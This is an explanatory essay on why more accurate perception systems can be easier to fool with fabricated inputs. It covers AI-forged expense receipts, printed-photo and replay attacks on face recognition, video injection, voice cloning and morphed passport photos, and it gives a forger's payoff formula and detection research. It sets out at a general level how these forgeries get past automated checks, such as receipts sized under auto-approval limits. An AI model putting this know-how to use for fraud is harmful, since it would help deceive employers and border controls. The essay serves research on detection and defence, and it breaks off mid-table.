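# When better perception makes a system easier to exploit through fabricated inputs

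## Reading an input correctly and knowing whether it is genuine

Organisations increasingly use software to read receipts, medical scans, web pages and faces at border gates. Engineers grade this software mostly by how often it extracts the right content. An employee might use an image generator to make a restaurant receipt, dated 12 March, for two lunches that nobody ate, with a total of $84.60. The company's expense system extracts the restaurant, date, tax and total correctly, finds the claim within policy and pays it. A more accurate system would have extracted the same figures.

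### Accuracy and authenticity

Perception accuracy is how often a system correctly extracts what a genuine input shows or says. An input is authentic if it comes from the source and event it appears to come from. A fabricated input is an image, document, recording or text that someone made or altered to lead a system to the conclusion they want. The *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) points out that when software reads a document and passes the text to a language model, a forger can make the whole chain act on false information by changing a single digit.

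Archivists have worked with a similar notion for a long time. In InterPARES Trust's *authenticity* entry, a record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. That still leaves open whether its content is true, and Gilliland-Swetland (2002) warns that authenticity is no guarantee of accuracy or completeness. A restaurant that overcharges issues an authentic receipt with a wrong total. Conversely, some employees in a survey that PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* describes had used AI to recreate a receipt they had lost, which is a fabricated document for a purchase that did happen. (More of them had invented the purchase.)

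A model's score for reading documents doesn't measure whether it can tell if they are genuine. For *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills and had models fill in 19 fields for each, such as the invoice number, the currency and the list of items. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's entries that are right with the share of the true entries it found; 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.74, GPT-5 reached 0.71, and a much smaller model that the team had trained for the task reached 0.80. Reviewers had checked every document for authenticity beforehand, so the test included no forgeries.

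*TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether Gemini 3 Pro and other models could tell 10,000 real screenshots and photographed papers from 10,000 AI-generated ones. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 93% of the real images but caught only 55% of the fakes, a detection rate that no one could have predicted from its reading score of 0.74. GPT-5.4 accepted 97% and caught 38%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% and caught 51%. These figures date from early 2026, and newer models have since replaced all three.

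In *Image Generation and Learning Strategy for Deep Document Forgery Detection*, Okamoto, Osada and colleagues (2023) blanked out, added and replaced text in document images, sometimes so crudely that the fonts and background colours visibly clashed. When they ran optical character recognition (OCR, software that turns pictures of text into text) on the results, the output reflected every edit. They concluded that this behaviour "cannot be said to be wrong", because OCR exists to report the text on the page, and that detecting forgeries requires a separate function. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions about information-rich images, likewise separates the role of forensic tools from that of models that reason over whatever evidence they receive.

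The two abilities can still share components. In *TextShield-R1*, Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain why training does not produce both by default: ordinary training rewards large-scale meaning, whereas tampering leaves small traces unrelated to meaning. When they first trained a model only to tell real photographs from fake ones, its later accuracy at classifying text images rose from 75.8% to 80.9%, but its accuracy at reading the tampered text fell from 21.9% to 12.7%. Adding practice at reading and at locating tampered regions raised both, to 88.1% and 47.6%. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) also suggests that the abilities can share components. Its image encoder, built for document reading, raised a tamper detector's F1 by 11.3 points to 93.3% after the developers adapted it to that task. However, the test collection, DocTamper, contains no untouched documents, so the result doesn't show how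 often the detector would wrongly flag one. Components built for reading can help detect forgeries, but developers still have to build the detector and test it separately.

### Fabricated inputs and adversarial examples

Most research on attacking perception systems concerns adversarial examples rather than fabricated inputs that the system reads correctly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) defines adversarial examples as malicious inputs crafted to make a model misclassify them. Usually, the attacker changes an image so slightly that its true label stays the same but the model's answer changes. For example, the model might output an 8 for an image that a person still sees as a 3.

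The system reads the forged lunch receipt correctly. A person would read $84.60 on it, the system outputs $84.60, and the forger depends on that. Eliminating misreadings therefore stops the adversarial example but not the forged receipt, and may even make the forgery work more reliably.

In a less familiar kind of adversarial example, which is closer to forgery, the attacker changes the input enough to alter its true label, but the model's answer stays the same because the model has learned to ignore a difference that matters. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) traces this to the standard training objective, which doesn't reward a model for using everything relevant to the label once a few features suffice. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that defences that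 made models less sensitive to small meaningless changes also made them worse at detecting small meaningful ones. In some cases, the model's answer was provably constant across a range of changes, even though some changes within that range led human labellers to give the image a different label.

### Three routes from better reading to more forgery

That trade-off is the theory behind the route of tolerance, a learned ability to ignore differences such as lighting or print quality. Suppose a supermarket replaces a coupon scanner that rejects creased and faded coupons with one that accepts them. The new scanner may also accept a photocopy, which is slightly paler and blurrier than the original, because it has learned to ignore the differences between the two. Whether this happens with a real system would have to be tested. Tramèr and colleagues studied small changes to images under a mathematical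 limit, and extending their work to photocopies is an analogy.

Reach is the range of content a system can take in. Suppose a traveller's translation app could once read only large printed signs, but can now also read handwritten notes taped beneath them. This helps the traveller, but it also means someone could use a false note to send travellers to the wrong platform. Such a note could not have deceived the old app, because it couldn't read handwriting.

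Reliance is the extent to which people or organisations base decisions on the system's output without another check. A shop manager counts the crates against every delivery note for a year, finds that the scanner has never misread one, and stops counting. The scanner is no easier to fool than before, but a false delivery note now costs the shop money. Expense systems formalise this reliance by automatically approving claims below a set amount. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, Verma Kunal, co-founder of the expense-software provider AppZen, describes AI-made receipts as sized to fall under that limit. His remark is evidence that forgers target automatically approved claims, but not that companies raised the limit because their software had begun to read better.

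All three routes compete with a simpler explanation, that forging became easier. ICAEW (2025), the English accountants' body, observes that doctoring receipts is an old trick that has never been easier, since free AI tools produce a convincing fake in seconds. If so, forgery would have grown even if the software that reads receipts had not improved. But *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested publicly available image generators on identity documents and found that they imitated the surface look but failed to reproduce the structural and forensic features. AI has therefore probably helped forgers of lunch receipts much more than forgers of passports, and the simpler explanation should be correspondingly stronger in some fields than in others.

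### The forger's payoff

A small formula keeps these explanations apart. Let a forger's expected payoff from one attempt be

E = (1 − d) r G − d L − c

where d is the chance of being caught, r the chance that the system reads the content as the forger intends, G the gain if the attempt succeeds, L the penalty on being caught, and c the cost of making the forgery. The forger collects G only if the forgery both escapes detection and gets read properly. The cost c falls due either way.

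The table works the formula through with invented numbers, holding G at 100 and L at 50.

| Invented case | r | d | c | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre reader | 0.60 | 0.30 | 10 | 17 |
| Better reader | 0.95 | 0.30 | 10 | 41.5 |
| Better reader, better detection | 0.95 | 0.60 | 10 | −2 |
| Mediocre reader, costly forging | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50 | −23 |
| Mediocre reader, cheap forging | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 | 26 |

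Better reading alone more than doubles the payoff. Setting E to zero and solving for d gives the detection rate at which forging stops paying:

d = (rG − c) / (rG + L)

With c at 10, that rate is about 0.45 for the mediocre reader and about 0.59 for the better one. If an organisation upgrades its reader but not its detection, its detection therefore has to meet a higher threshold than before. The last two rows show the rival explanation, in which the reader stays the same and forging goes from unprofitable to profitable only because c falls.

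Tolerance and reach mainly affect r, and reach can raise it from zero to a substantial value. Reliance affects G when larger sums are transferred based on the system's output, and d when people stop checking. The variable d covers much more than a detector's score on an image, since checks that don't involve examining the image also raise it. For example, *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends that accountants reconcile a transfer screenshot against the ledger and that recipients of an official notice confirm it with the institution that supposedly issued it.

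The formula could mislead if r is treated as the same thing as perception accuracy. Accuracy is an average over genuine inputs, including crumpled, faded and badly photographed ones, whereas a forger chooses how legible to make the forgery. A mediocre reader might manage 60% on real receipts and nearly 100% on clean fakes. In that case r was already high, and a more accurate reader would add almost nothing to the forger's payoff. This seems to me the most serious theoretical objection to the idea that better perception makes a system easier to exploit, and it is strongest for typed documents, where legibility is easy to arrange.

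The other is that the formula lets r rise while d stays fixed, but better reading can raise d as well. A system can notice that a receipt's items don't add up to its total only if it reports the items accurately. Wang and colleagues found that models, Gemini 3 Pro in particular, occasionally changed a price or made up a tax line to make the sum come out right, which would hide a forger's arithmetic mistake. In *DocShield*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses contradictions in the text, such as a baseball card that lists a batting average of .381 for a player whose hits and at-bats give .281. Without those clues, its F1 for detection fell from 93.2% to 81.2%. The full detector still missed forgeries that were visually flawless and internally consistent, as a fake receipt for an $84.60 lunch can easily be.

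Detection from appearance is improving too, at least for some images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports the result stated in its title but notes that the models' confidence is less well matched to their correctness. Human suspicion is not a safe alternative for paperwork. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people wrongly called real receipts and lists synthetic in 51.3% of cases, often pointing to creases and warping that thermal paper acquires naturally. The formula covers only the forger's side, so it omits the harm of turning away honest claimants.

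### What would count as evidence

Counting forgeries year by year cannot separate the explanations, because systems became better at reading inputs over the same period that image generators became cheap. A better test is to give the same forgeries to systems that differ in accuracy. The cost of forging, c, is then the same for every system, so it cannot explain differences between them. If the more accurate systems accept more of the forgeries because the less accurate ones fail to extract the content, then accuracy itself is raising the reward. If all the systems accept them about equally often, the explanation is cheaper forging or reliance. To isolate reliance, researchers could keep the system and the forgeries fixed and vary how much a person checks afterwards.

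The test set must also contain genuine inputs. Zeng and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro detects forgeries with 99.9% accuracy on T-SROIE, a collection of altered receipts, but with 78.7% accuracy on their own mixed collection. T-SROIE contains no real images, as Qu and colleagues note, so a system that always answered "forged" would score 100%.

Controlled comparisons of this sort are feasible. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, ran both sets through the same image generators at the same settings, and adjusted each detector to accept 95% of the real pictures. One of the stronger detectors caught 73% of the fake scenes and 59% of the fake documents. Because the generators and settings were identical, the gap suggests that the documents themselves made detection harder. A study of how reading accuracy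 affects exploitability would need to vary the system reading the forgeries while holding everything else constant. It would also need to record, for each forgery, whether the system extracted the content and whether it acted on it.

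## Photographs and replays shown to face recognition cameras

Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (*Deeply Vulnerable*, 2017) showed the same printed photographs and replayed videos to five face recognition systems of differing accuracy. The most accurate system accepted 99.9% of these copies. The least accurate accepted 94.4% at one setting and 36.1% at another, so whether greater accuracy made the systems much easier to fool depends largely on which setting is the fair comparison.

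### How a face verification system reaches a decision

Face verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be, for example when a customer opens a bank account by phone or a traveller holds a passport to a border gate. The system starts from one or more reference photographs of the rightful user and stores a numerical summary of each, called a template. When someone later claims that identity, the system does the following:

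1. It finds the face in the new image, then rotates, crops and resizes it so that the eyes fall in a standard position.
2. It converts the result into a new template, which is a list of 128 numbers in one of the five systems and 4,096 in another.
3. It compares the new template with the stored one and computes a similarity score.
4. It accepts the person if the score reaches a preset threshold and otherwise rejects them.

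The neural networks in the 2017 study used cosine similarity for the third step. For templates A and B,

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional, and it falls as they diverge. Hadid, Evans and colleagues (2015) write in *Biometrics systems under spoofing attack* that a good template changes little with expression, pose and lighting but differs a lot from one person to the next.

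The false match rate is how often the system accepts someone who shows their own face but claims another person's identity. The false non-match rate is how often it rejects the rightful user. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. A gate with a false match rate of 0.1% and a false non-match rate of 2% would admit about one in 1,000 people who tried a stranger's passport and turn away 20 in 1,000 rightful holders.

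Testers measure both rates using people who show their own live faces, so a system could score perfectly on both and still accept a photograph. Showing the camera a copy instead of the live person is called a presentation attack, and testers separately measure the share of these attacks that the matcher accepts.

### Five systems, the same copies

Three of the five systems were neural networks: VGG-Face, LightCNN and an open-source version of FaceNet. The fourth, inter-session variability modelling (ISV), is an older statistical method that cuts the face into small overlapping blocks and describes each with hand-chosen features. The fifth, ROC-SDK, is a commercial product from Rank One Computing, which doesn't publish how the product works.

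Mohammadi and his co-authors first measured ordinary accuracy on MOBIO, a public collection of genuine mobile phone recordings. They then used three public collections that also contain attacks: REPLAY-ATTACK (2012), MSU-MFSD (2015) and REPLAY-MOBILE (2016). The attacks were printed photographs, and photographs or videos shown on phones, tablets and a monitor. For each system, they chose a threshold using one group of people and tested it on another, comparing each attack with the enrolled identity of the person it showed.

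They did this at two thresholds. On the group used for tuning, the balanced threshold makes the false match and false non-match rates roughly equal, and the strict threshold brings the false match rate down to 0.1%. The table gives results, in per cent, for the three attack collections combined. Average error is the mean of the two rates.

| System | Average error, balanced | Copies accepted, balanced | Rightful users rejected, strict | Copies accepted, strict |
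|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.3 | 99.9 | 0.5 | 99.8 |
| LightCNN | 1.2 | 99.8 | 1.7 | 99.6 |
| VGG-Face | 1.2 | 97.0 | 3.8 | 92.7 |
| ROC-SDK | 4.9 | 87.8 | 6.7 | 84.5 |
| ISV | 7.3 | 94.4 | 45.0 | 36.1 |

The neural networks accepted more than 90% of the copies in every collection at both thresholds, and often more than 98%. FaceNet made the fewest errors on genuine inputs and accepted the most copies. Mohammadi and colleagues concluded from this that more accurate face recognition systems are more vulnerable to presentation attacks.

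The two weaker systems fit that rule less well. At the balanced threshold, ISV made more errors than ROC-SDK but also accepted more copies. ROC-SDK failed to produce a template for some images, perhaps because it discards poor-quality pictures, and this could explain why it accepted fewer copies, regardless of its accuracy. The researchers couldn't check this because the product is closed. VGG-Face and LightCNN had the same average error, but the shares of copies they accepted differed by almost three percentage points.

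ISV accepted only 36.1% of copies, but at the same setting it rejected 45% of rightful users. On REPLAY-MOBILE alone it accepted 14.8% of copies and rejected 50.1% of rightful users, which Mohammadi and his co-authors regard as useless in practice. At the balanced threshold, where ISV would be usable, it accepted 92% of the copies in that collection. Replacing ISV with FaceNet at a usable setting raises r, the chance in the payoff formula that the system reads the forgery as intended, only from about 94% to nearly 100%, because ISV already accepted most copies.

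A better argument for the effect of accuracy is that people rely more on accurate systems. No bank would let a machine that turns away 45% of its customers decide who gets an account. An accurate matcher makes it practical to run checks unattended, which is when a photograph is most useful to a forger. The 2017 experiment didn't measure this effect because it changed only the matcher.

Five systems is also a very small sample for establishing a correlation, and the networks differed from the others in design and training data as well as in accuracy. The 3,220 attack samples behind the combined figures came from 47 people. The published confidence intervals are as wide as they would be if every sample were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

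### Why a matcher might score a copy like a live face

Mohammadi and his co-authors suggest that the networks compensate for the differences between live faces and copies, and so give the two similar scores. A printed photograph differs from a live face in colour, sharpness and lighting, and tolerating such differences helps a network recognise the same person in a dim corridor and in bright sun.

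ISV's results at the strict threshold offer some support. On REPLAY-MOBILE it accepted 49.9% of rightful users and 14.8% of copies, so the copies tended to score lower than the live faces. FaceNet, on the same collection and with the threshold set the same way, accepted 99.5% of rightful users and 99.8% of copies. ISV, the older method, retained some sensitivity to the difference between a face and a picture of one, though too little to be useful at a practical threshold, while FaceNet shows hardly any. But the study recorded scores and did not examine what the networks had learned to ignore. A more direct test would be to train one network several times with increasing variation in lighting and image quality, and check whether the scores of copies rise along with accuracy.

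The idea is older than these networks. Mohammadi and colleagues report that TABULA RASA, a European research project on attacks against biometric systems, found that more accurate face recognition systems tended to be more vulnerable. The project first measured how face, fingerprint and iris systems performed without any attack, in its *Evaluation of baseline ICAO biometric systems*. In their account of the project's lessons, Hadid and colleagues add that gait recognition was more robust to attack than fingerprint recognition, although fingerprints identify people more accurately. This looks like a similar pattern, but the cost and quality of the forgeries could explain it just as well, because copying someone's walk is a different task from copying their fingerprint.

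### Copies and imitations

Later work mostly agrees with the 2017 result for faithful copies. *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (2021), which studied attacks during the period when many people wore face masks, compared three neural networks and found that each accepted copies about as often as it accepted rightful users. SphereFace accepted fewer copies, but also far fewer rightful users. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* and found success rates above 90% for printed photographs and replays, with few exceptions. They also read the evidence as suggesting that systems which do better on genuine images are more vulnerable to attack.

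The rule does not hold for forgeries that only approximate the target's face. In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020), people wore makeup to resemble someone else. The matcher was very accurate, rejecting about three rightful users in 10,000 at a false match rate of 0.1%. It gave genuine faces an average score of 0.945, strangers 0.057 and impostors wearing makeup 0.168. Only 6.3% of the makeup attempts succeeded at that threshold, but 17.1% succeeded when the false match rate was loosened to 1%.

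Silicone masks gave a similar result in a study that Ibsen and his co-authors summarise. Two commercial systems accepted at most 28.2% of the masks at a false match rate of 0.1%, and rejected them at 0.01%. Wax figures were much more likely to be accepted. In *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019), OpenFace and Face++ accepted 92% to 97% of them at the recommended thresholds, and the commercial system VeriLook accepted 76% to 88%.

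Accuracy appears to have opposite effects on the two kinds of forgery. A photograph reproduces the target's features, so a matcher that recognises those features more reliably will also accept the photograph more reliably. Makeup leaves the impostor's bone structure unchanged, and a better matcher is more likely to detect it. A more accurate matcher also lets its operator set a stricter threshold without rejecting many rightful users. The stricter threshold helps against a poor mask but does almost nothing against a good photograph. FaceNet accepted 99.9% of copies at the balanced threshold and 99.8% at the strict one.

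### Detecting the copy is a separate job

Engineers who build matchers can fairly reply that a photograph of Anna does show Anna, and that nobody trained the matcher to tell skin from paper. Mohammadi and his co-authors accept the point. They note that the three networks and ISV were not designed to resist attacks, and they argue for adding a defence.

That defence is presentation attack detection, a component that detects whether a live person is in front of the camera. It may use blinking, depth, the way skin reflects light, or the loss of fine texture when a picture is printed or shown on a screen and then captured by a second camera. Hadid and colleagues tested a texture detector in front of a statistical face matcher on REPLAY-ATTACK. They held the false rejection rate at 1% and tuned the detector to wrongly flag between 1% and 5% of genuine attempts. The share of attacks accepted fell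 from 80% to just over 5%.

This component raises d in the payoff formula and leaves r unchanged. A highly accurate matcher with a good detector is therefore safer than a mediocre matcher with none, and the relation between accuracy and vulnerability in the 2017 study holds only for matchers working alone. This is reassuring only to the extent that detectors also catch attacks their developers didn't anticipate.

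Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* that detectors do well when the training and test images come from the same collection, but still do much worse when the cameras, lighting or kinds of attack change. (A morph blends two people's faces into one photograph and is used to attack the reference image, not the live check.) They tried 16 multimodal language models and 30 image encoders, all pretrained for general purposes, as starting points for detectors. After further training on attacks, their models achieved the best results so far in tests across collections. However, two of their four collections of presentation attacks were REPLAY-ATTACK and MSU-MFSD, which Mohammadi and colleagues had used nine years earlier, so good results on those two are weak evidence of how well the models would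 detect attacks made with current screens and printers.

Ibsen and colleagues tested five existing detection approaches on an unfamiliar attack, T-shirts with a face printed on them. In the database they used, people wore 100 different shirts for 1,608 presentations. Two face recognition systems had accepted about 99% of such attacks in earlier tests under realistic conditions. The best detection approach, a combination of several methods, had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. At that setting it misses about one attack in eight, and a border gate using it would wrongly stop about 125 of every 1,000 honest travellers. They describe this error rate as comparable to the state of the art for kinds of attack that a detector hasn't seen.

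A simple rule then did much better, with no change to how well the system recognises faces. The rule checks where the face sits relative to the body, and it separated all the shirt attacks from 152 genuine presentations. Existing detectors examine a tightly cropped face, and the crop removes the evidence that the face is on somebody's chest. The rule assumes that only one person is in view and is specific to this attack, so it can supplement a general detector but not replace one.

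### Video that never passes through the camera

A presentation attack involves showing something to a real camera. In an injection attack, the forger inserts altered or synthetic video into the data stream between the camera and the face comparison software. This does not require paper, a screen or a second camera, so a detector that looks for the traces they leave may find nothing.

The main test standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is limited to attacks at the capture device. Busch, who convenes the working group on these standards, likewise lists attacks on data transmission separately from attacks on the camera in *Presentation Attack Detection* (2024). A product can therefore pass every presentation attack test and still be vulnerable to injected video.

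The identity proofing volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A-4, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, requires identity services that compare a face with a claimed identity to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better. Services that capture the face remotely must also use presentation attack detection, and the system must accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks.

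The permitted share of accepted copies is thus up to 700 times the permitted share of accepted strangers. The two limits apply to different kinds of attempt, but the gap gives an idea of how far recognition has advanced beyond detection. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened the limit on strangers from 1 in 1,000, partly because the technology had improved. The FaceNet figures suggest that tightening that limit would do little to keep out a good photograph.

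On injection, NIST states that comparing a captured face with a reference doesn't prevent the attack, and that live capture and presentation attack detection make it harder without covering every case. Its further requirements for remote checks include:

- technical controls that increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the video, such as detecting virtual cameras and device emulators
- analysis of all submitted media for signs of manipulation, using software tested on both forged and genuine material
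- an authenticated, protected channel for the data
- random prompts to the applicant, such as a request to move, when a human agent conducts the session by video

NIST also recommends, but does not require, that services authenticate the sensor or have the device attest to its own integrity. These measures come closer to guaranteeing authenticity than any analysis of the picture, because they check where the data came from. The section does not limit the share of injected or forged media that may get through. Services must document which forgeries they tested and how many they missed, and give these results on request to organisations that rely on their services.

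Certification has only recently begun to cover injection attacks. In July 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, released criteria for the new revision, which requires injection attack detection (Biometric Update, *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*). One supplier, iProov (2025), says it passed a laboratory test against the European specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, at the "High" level in September 2025.

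### Cloned voices

Speaker verification follows the same steps as face verification, with a recording in place of the photograph. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that voice cloning models trained on very small samples easily got past commercial systems. Detectors again struggled with synthesis methods they had not been trained on.

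In speaker verification, by contrast, more accurate systems seem to be less vulnerable. In a test of eight systems against 29 kinds of synthetic speech, made with both older and recent methods, the newer systems resisted somewhat better, though speech synthesis had improved faster than verification. Equally accurate systems can also differ in how vulnerable they are. In a very small test with four speakers, three systems made no errors on genuine recordings, but two of them gave cloned voices high scores and accepted them, while the third rejected clones more often.

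The difference from faces makes sense if a cloned voice is more like makeup than a photograph. Older synthesis only approximated the target's voice, so a more accurate verifier could detect the discrepancies. That advantage should shrink as cloning improves. A replayed recording of the target's real voice is a closer counterpart to the printed photograph, but neither comparison included one.

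## Blended passport photographs and the most accurate face matchers

In many countries, people applying for a passport supply their own photograph. An applicant can therefore submit a morph, a picture that blends the applicant's face with another person's. If the passport office accepts it, both people may be able to travel on the passport. Several researchers have reported that more accurate face matchers accept more morphs. Comparisons of matchers have produced mixed results, which depend heavily on how operators set the matcher's threshold.

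### How one passport serves two people

A detector for printed pictures and replayed videos won't catch a traveller with a morphed passport, because the traveller presents a live face at the border gate.

*Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues, 2020) outlines how the fraud works. Someone who can't travel under their own name finds an accomplice, ideally one with a similar face. The accomplice applies for a passport with a morph of their two faces. An official finds the photograph plausible and issues the passport, which the accomplice then lends to the other person.

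The official and the gate both check for resemblance. They have to allow for a new haircut or several years of ageing, and a morph of two similar people can fall within that allowance. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, note that people easily recognise a morph of two faces they know, but mistake a morph of two strangers for another stranger. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Teaching them about morphs improved their performance by only 10 per cent.

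In 2018 a German activist reportedly obtained a passport with a photograph that blended his face with an Italian politician's, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials’ trustworthiness a growing problem*. Two years later, several passengers on one flight got through automatic gates with morphed passports before a Polish border guard caught one. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* reports that they wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000. In the payoff formula, G is therefore large, and c is small because morphing software is cheap or free.

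Nobody knows how common morphs are. At a conference in 2020, 61% of poll respondents said their country or organisation had detected between one and ten morphs in the past five years, and 15% said more than 500. The cases that Ngan and Grother cite were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work.

### The morphing attack paradox

Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues use the term "morphing attack paradox" in *TetraLoss* (2024) for the claim that a matcher becomes more vulnerable to blended photographs, or morphs, as it gets better at recognising people. Biometric Update reported that Mei Ngan, who runs morph tests at NIST, made the same claim at a conference in 2020. She also said that the algorithms best at rejecting morphs were the most likely to reject rightful users.

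Two papers from one research group also state this result: *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues, 2020) and *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues, 2022). Both compare it to the earlier finding on printed photographs and replays. Sébastien Marcel co-wrote both papers and the one that reported the earlier finding, so the three are not fully independent.

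The table uses invented scores to illustrate how the paradox could arise. It lists the average similarity score each matcher assigns to a rightful holder and to a stranger. A morph is assumed to score halfway between them.

| Invented matcher | Rightful holder | Stranger | Halfway morph | Threshold | Result for the morph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Accepted |
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rejected |

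The thresholds differ because operators choose them to limit false matches. The weak matcher's scores for strangers vary widely around 0.2, and a few come close to 0.5, so its operator has to set the threshold at 0.5. The strong matcher's scores for strangers cluster near 0.1, so a threshold of 0.35 keeps out just as many of them. Moving from the weak matcher to the strong one helps the forger because it raises the morph's score by 0.1 and lowers the threshold by 0.15.

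If g is the average score of a rightful holder, s that of a stranger and t the threshold, a halfway morph passes when

(g + s) / 2 ≥ t

The strong matcher could also reject this morph with a threshold of 0.6, and it would still accept nearly all rightful holders, provided their scores stay close to 0.9. But an operator who measures accuracy only on people showing their own passports has no reason to choose 0.6, because 0.35 already meets the target for false matches and rejects fewer travellers.

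### A measured version of the threshold effect

Marriott and his co-authors, some of whom worked for the face recognition company IDEMIA, observed this with real matchers. They made morphs from a public collection of photographs of 5,478 people, pairing each person with the most similar of 50 others chosen at random. One kind of morph was a computer-generated face midway between the two originals. The other directly targeted the features that face matchers measure. They then compared a matcher from 2017 with one from 2019.

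| | 2017 matcher | 2019 matcher | 2019 matcher, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 550,000 |
| Rightful users rejected | 0.73% | 0.25% | 0.73% |
| Midway morphs accepted | 1.99% | 2.96% | 0.07% |
| Feature-based morphs accepted | 3.88% | 2.34% | 0.00% |

At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the newer matcher accepted one and a half times as many midway morphs as the older one, but fewer of the other kind. Marriott and colleagues attribute the increase to the threshold. The newer matcher was better at telling midway morphs from genuine pairs, but it had improved even more at telling strangers from genuine pairs. The threshold that accepted one stranger in 100,000 therefore dropped further than the morphs' scores did.

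The last column shows that almost no morphs get through if the operator keeps the old rate of rejected travellers and uses the whole improvement to tighten the threshold. On this evidence, better perception benefits the forger only when the operator uses the improvement to reject fewer travellers. The low percentages are a poor guide to border gates, because these morphs came from one type of image generator and most pairs were not close lookalikes.

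Results from Ibsen and colleagues suggest that thresholds could be tightened before too many rightful users are rejected, although they object to stricter thresholds on that ground. For ArcFace, a widely used matcher, the share of morphs accepted plus the share of rightful users rejected fell from 0.76 at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 to 0.28 at 1 in 100,000. Almost no rightful users were rejected at either setting. Ibsen and colleagues expect rejections to rise at stricter settings than these, and the test photographs were probably easier to match than those from a busy gate. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends a rate of 1 in 1,000, at which most of the morphs in this test were accepted.

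### What NIST has measured

NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation plots two rates for each matcher: the morph match rate, which is the share of morphs that match both people in them, and the miss rate, which is the share of rightful users the matcher rejects when given ordinary photographs. NIST sets each matcher's threshold to produce a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. A matcher that becomes more accurate can therefore lower its threshold, so the plot is well suited to showing the paradox but doesn't show what would happen if operators kept their thresholds high.

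Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, give values for a few of the matchers on the plot as it stood in November 2022:

| Matcher | Miss rate | Morph match rate |
|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | under 1% | 24% |
| visteam_003 | 1.2% | 39% |
| tinkoff-001 | 2.4% | 11% |
| visteam_001, designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |

The least accurate of the four matchers accepted the fewest morphs, consistent with the paradox. But cybercore-002 was more accurate than visteam_003 and accepted far fewer morphs, so equally usable matchers can differ greatly in vulnerability. The four were picked as examples for a presentation and may not be typical.

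At a European Association for Biometrics workshop in May 2026, Ngan showed graphs of trends over time for five leading developers (Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC). Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that their miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all. *NIST Symposium*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, shows that the miss rate of ROC, then called Rank One Computing, fell from 28% to below 0.2% between 2017 and 2023, at a strict setting of one false match per million.

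If accuracy by itself made matchers more vulnerable, a change of that size should have raised the morph match rate considerably, unless the rate was already close to its ceiling. Ngan's graphs support the more modest claim that developers have made their products much better at recognising people without making them much better at rejecting morphs. Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna, who hosted the workshop, was somewhat more optimistic. According to Biometric Update, her early results suggest that matchers are improving against morphs, but that morphs are improving too. Her measure counts how many live images match each morph, and on how many systems, so it could detect progress that NIST's does not.

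### Five matchers on the same morphs

Sarkar and colleagues tested FaceNet, VGG-Face and ISV, which the 2017 experiment also tested, along with another neural network, ArcFace, and another older method, which uses hand-designed Gabor filters. The table shows the percentage of morphs that each system accepted as the reference photograph, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The morphs were made with one common open-source tool. FRLL, FERET and FRGC are public collections of face photographs. The accuracy figures come from LFW, which Marriott and colleagues also used.

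| Matcher | Accuracy on LFW | FRLL | FERET | FRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.63% | 83.3 | 41.1 | 6.9 |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 59.8 | 34.6 | 11.9 |
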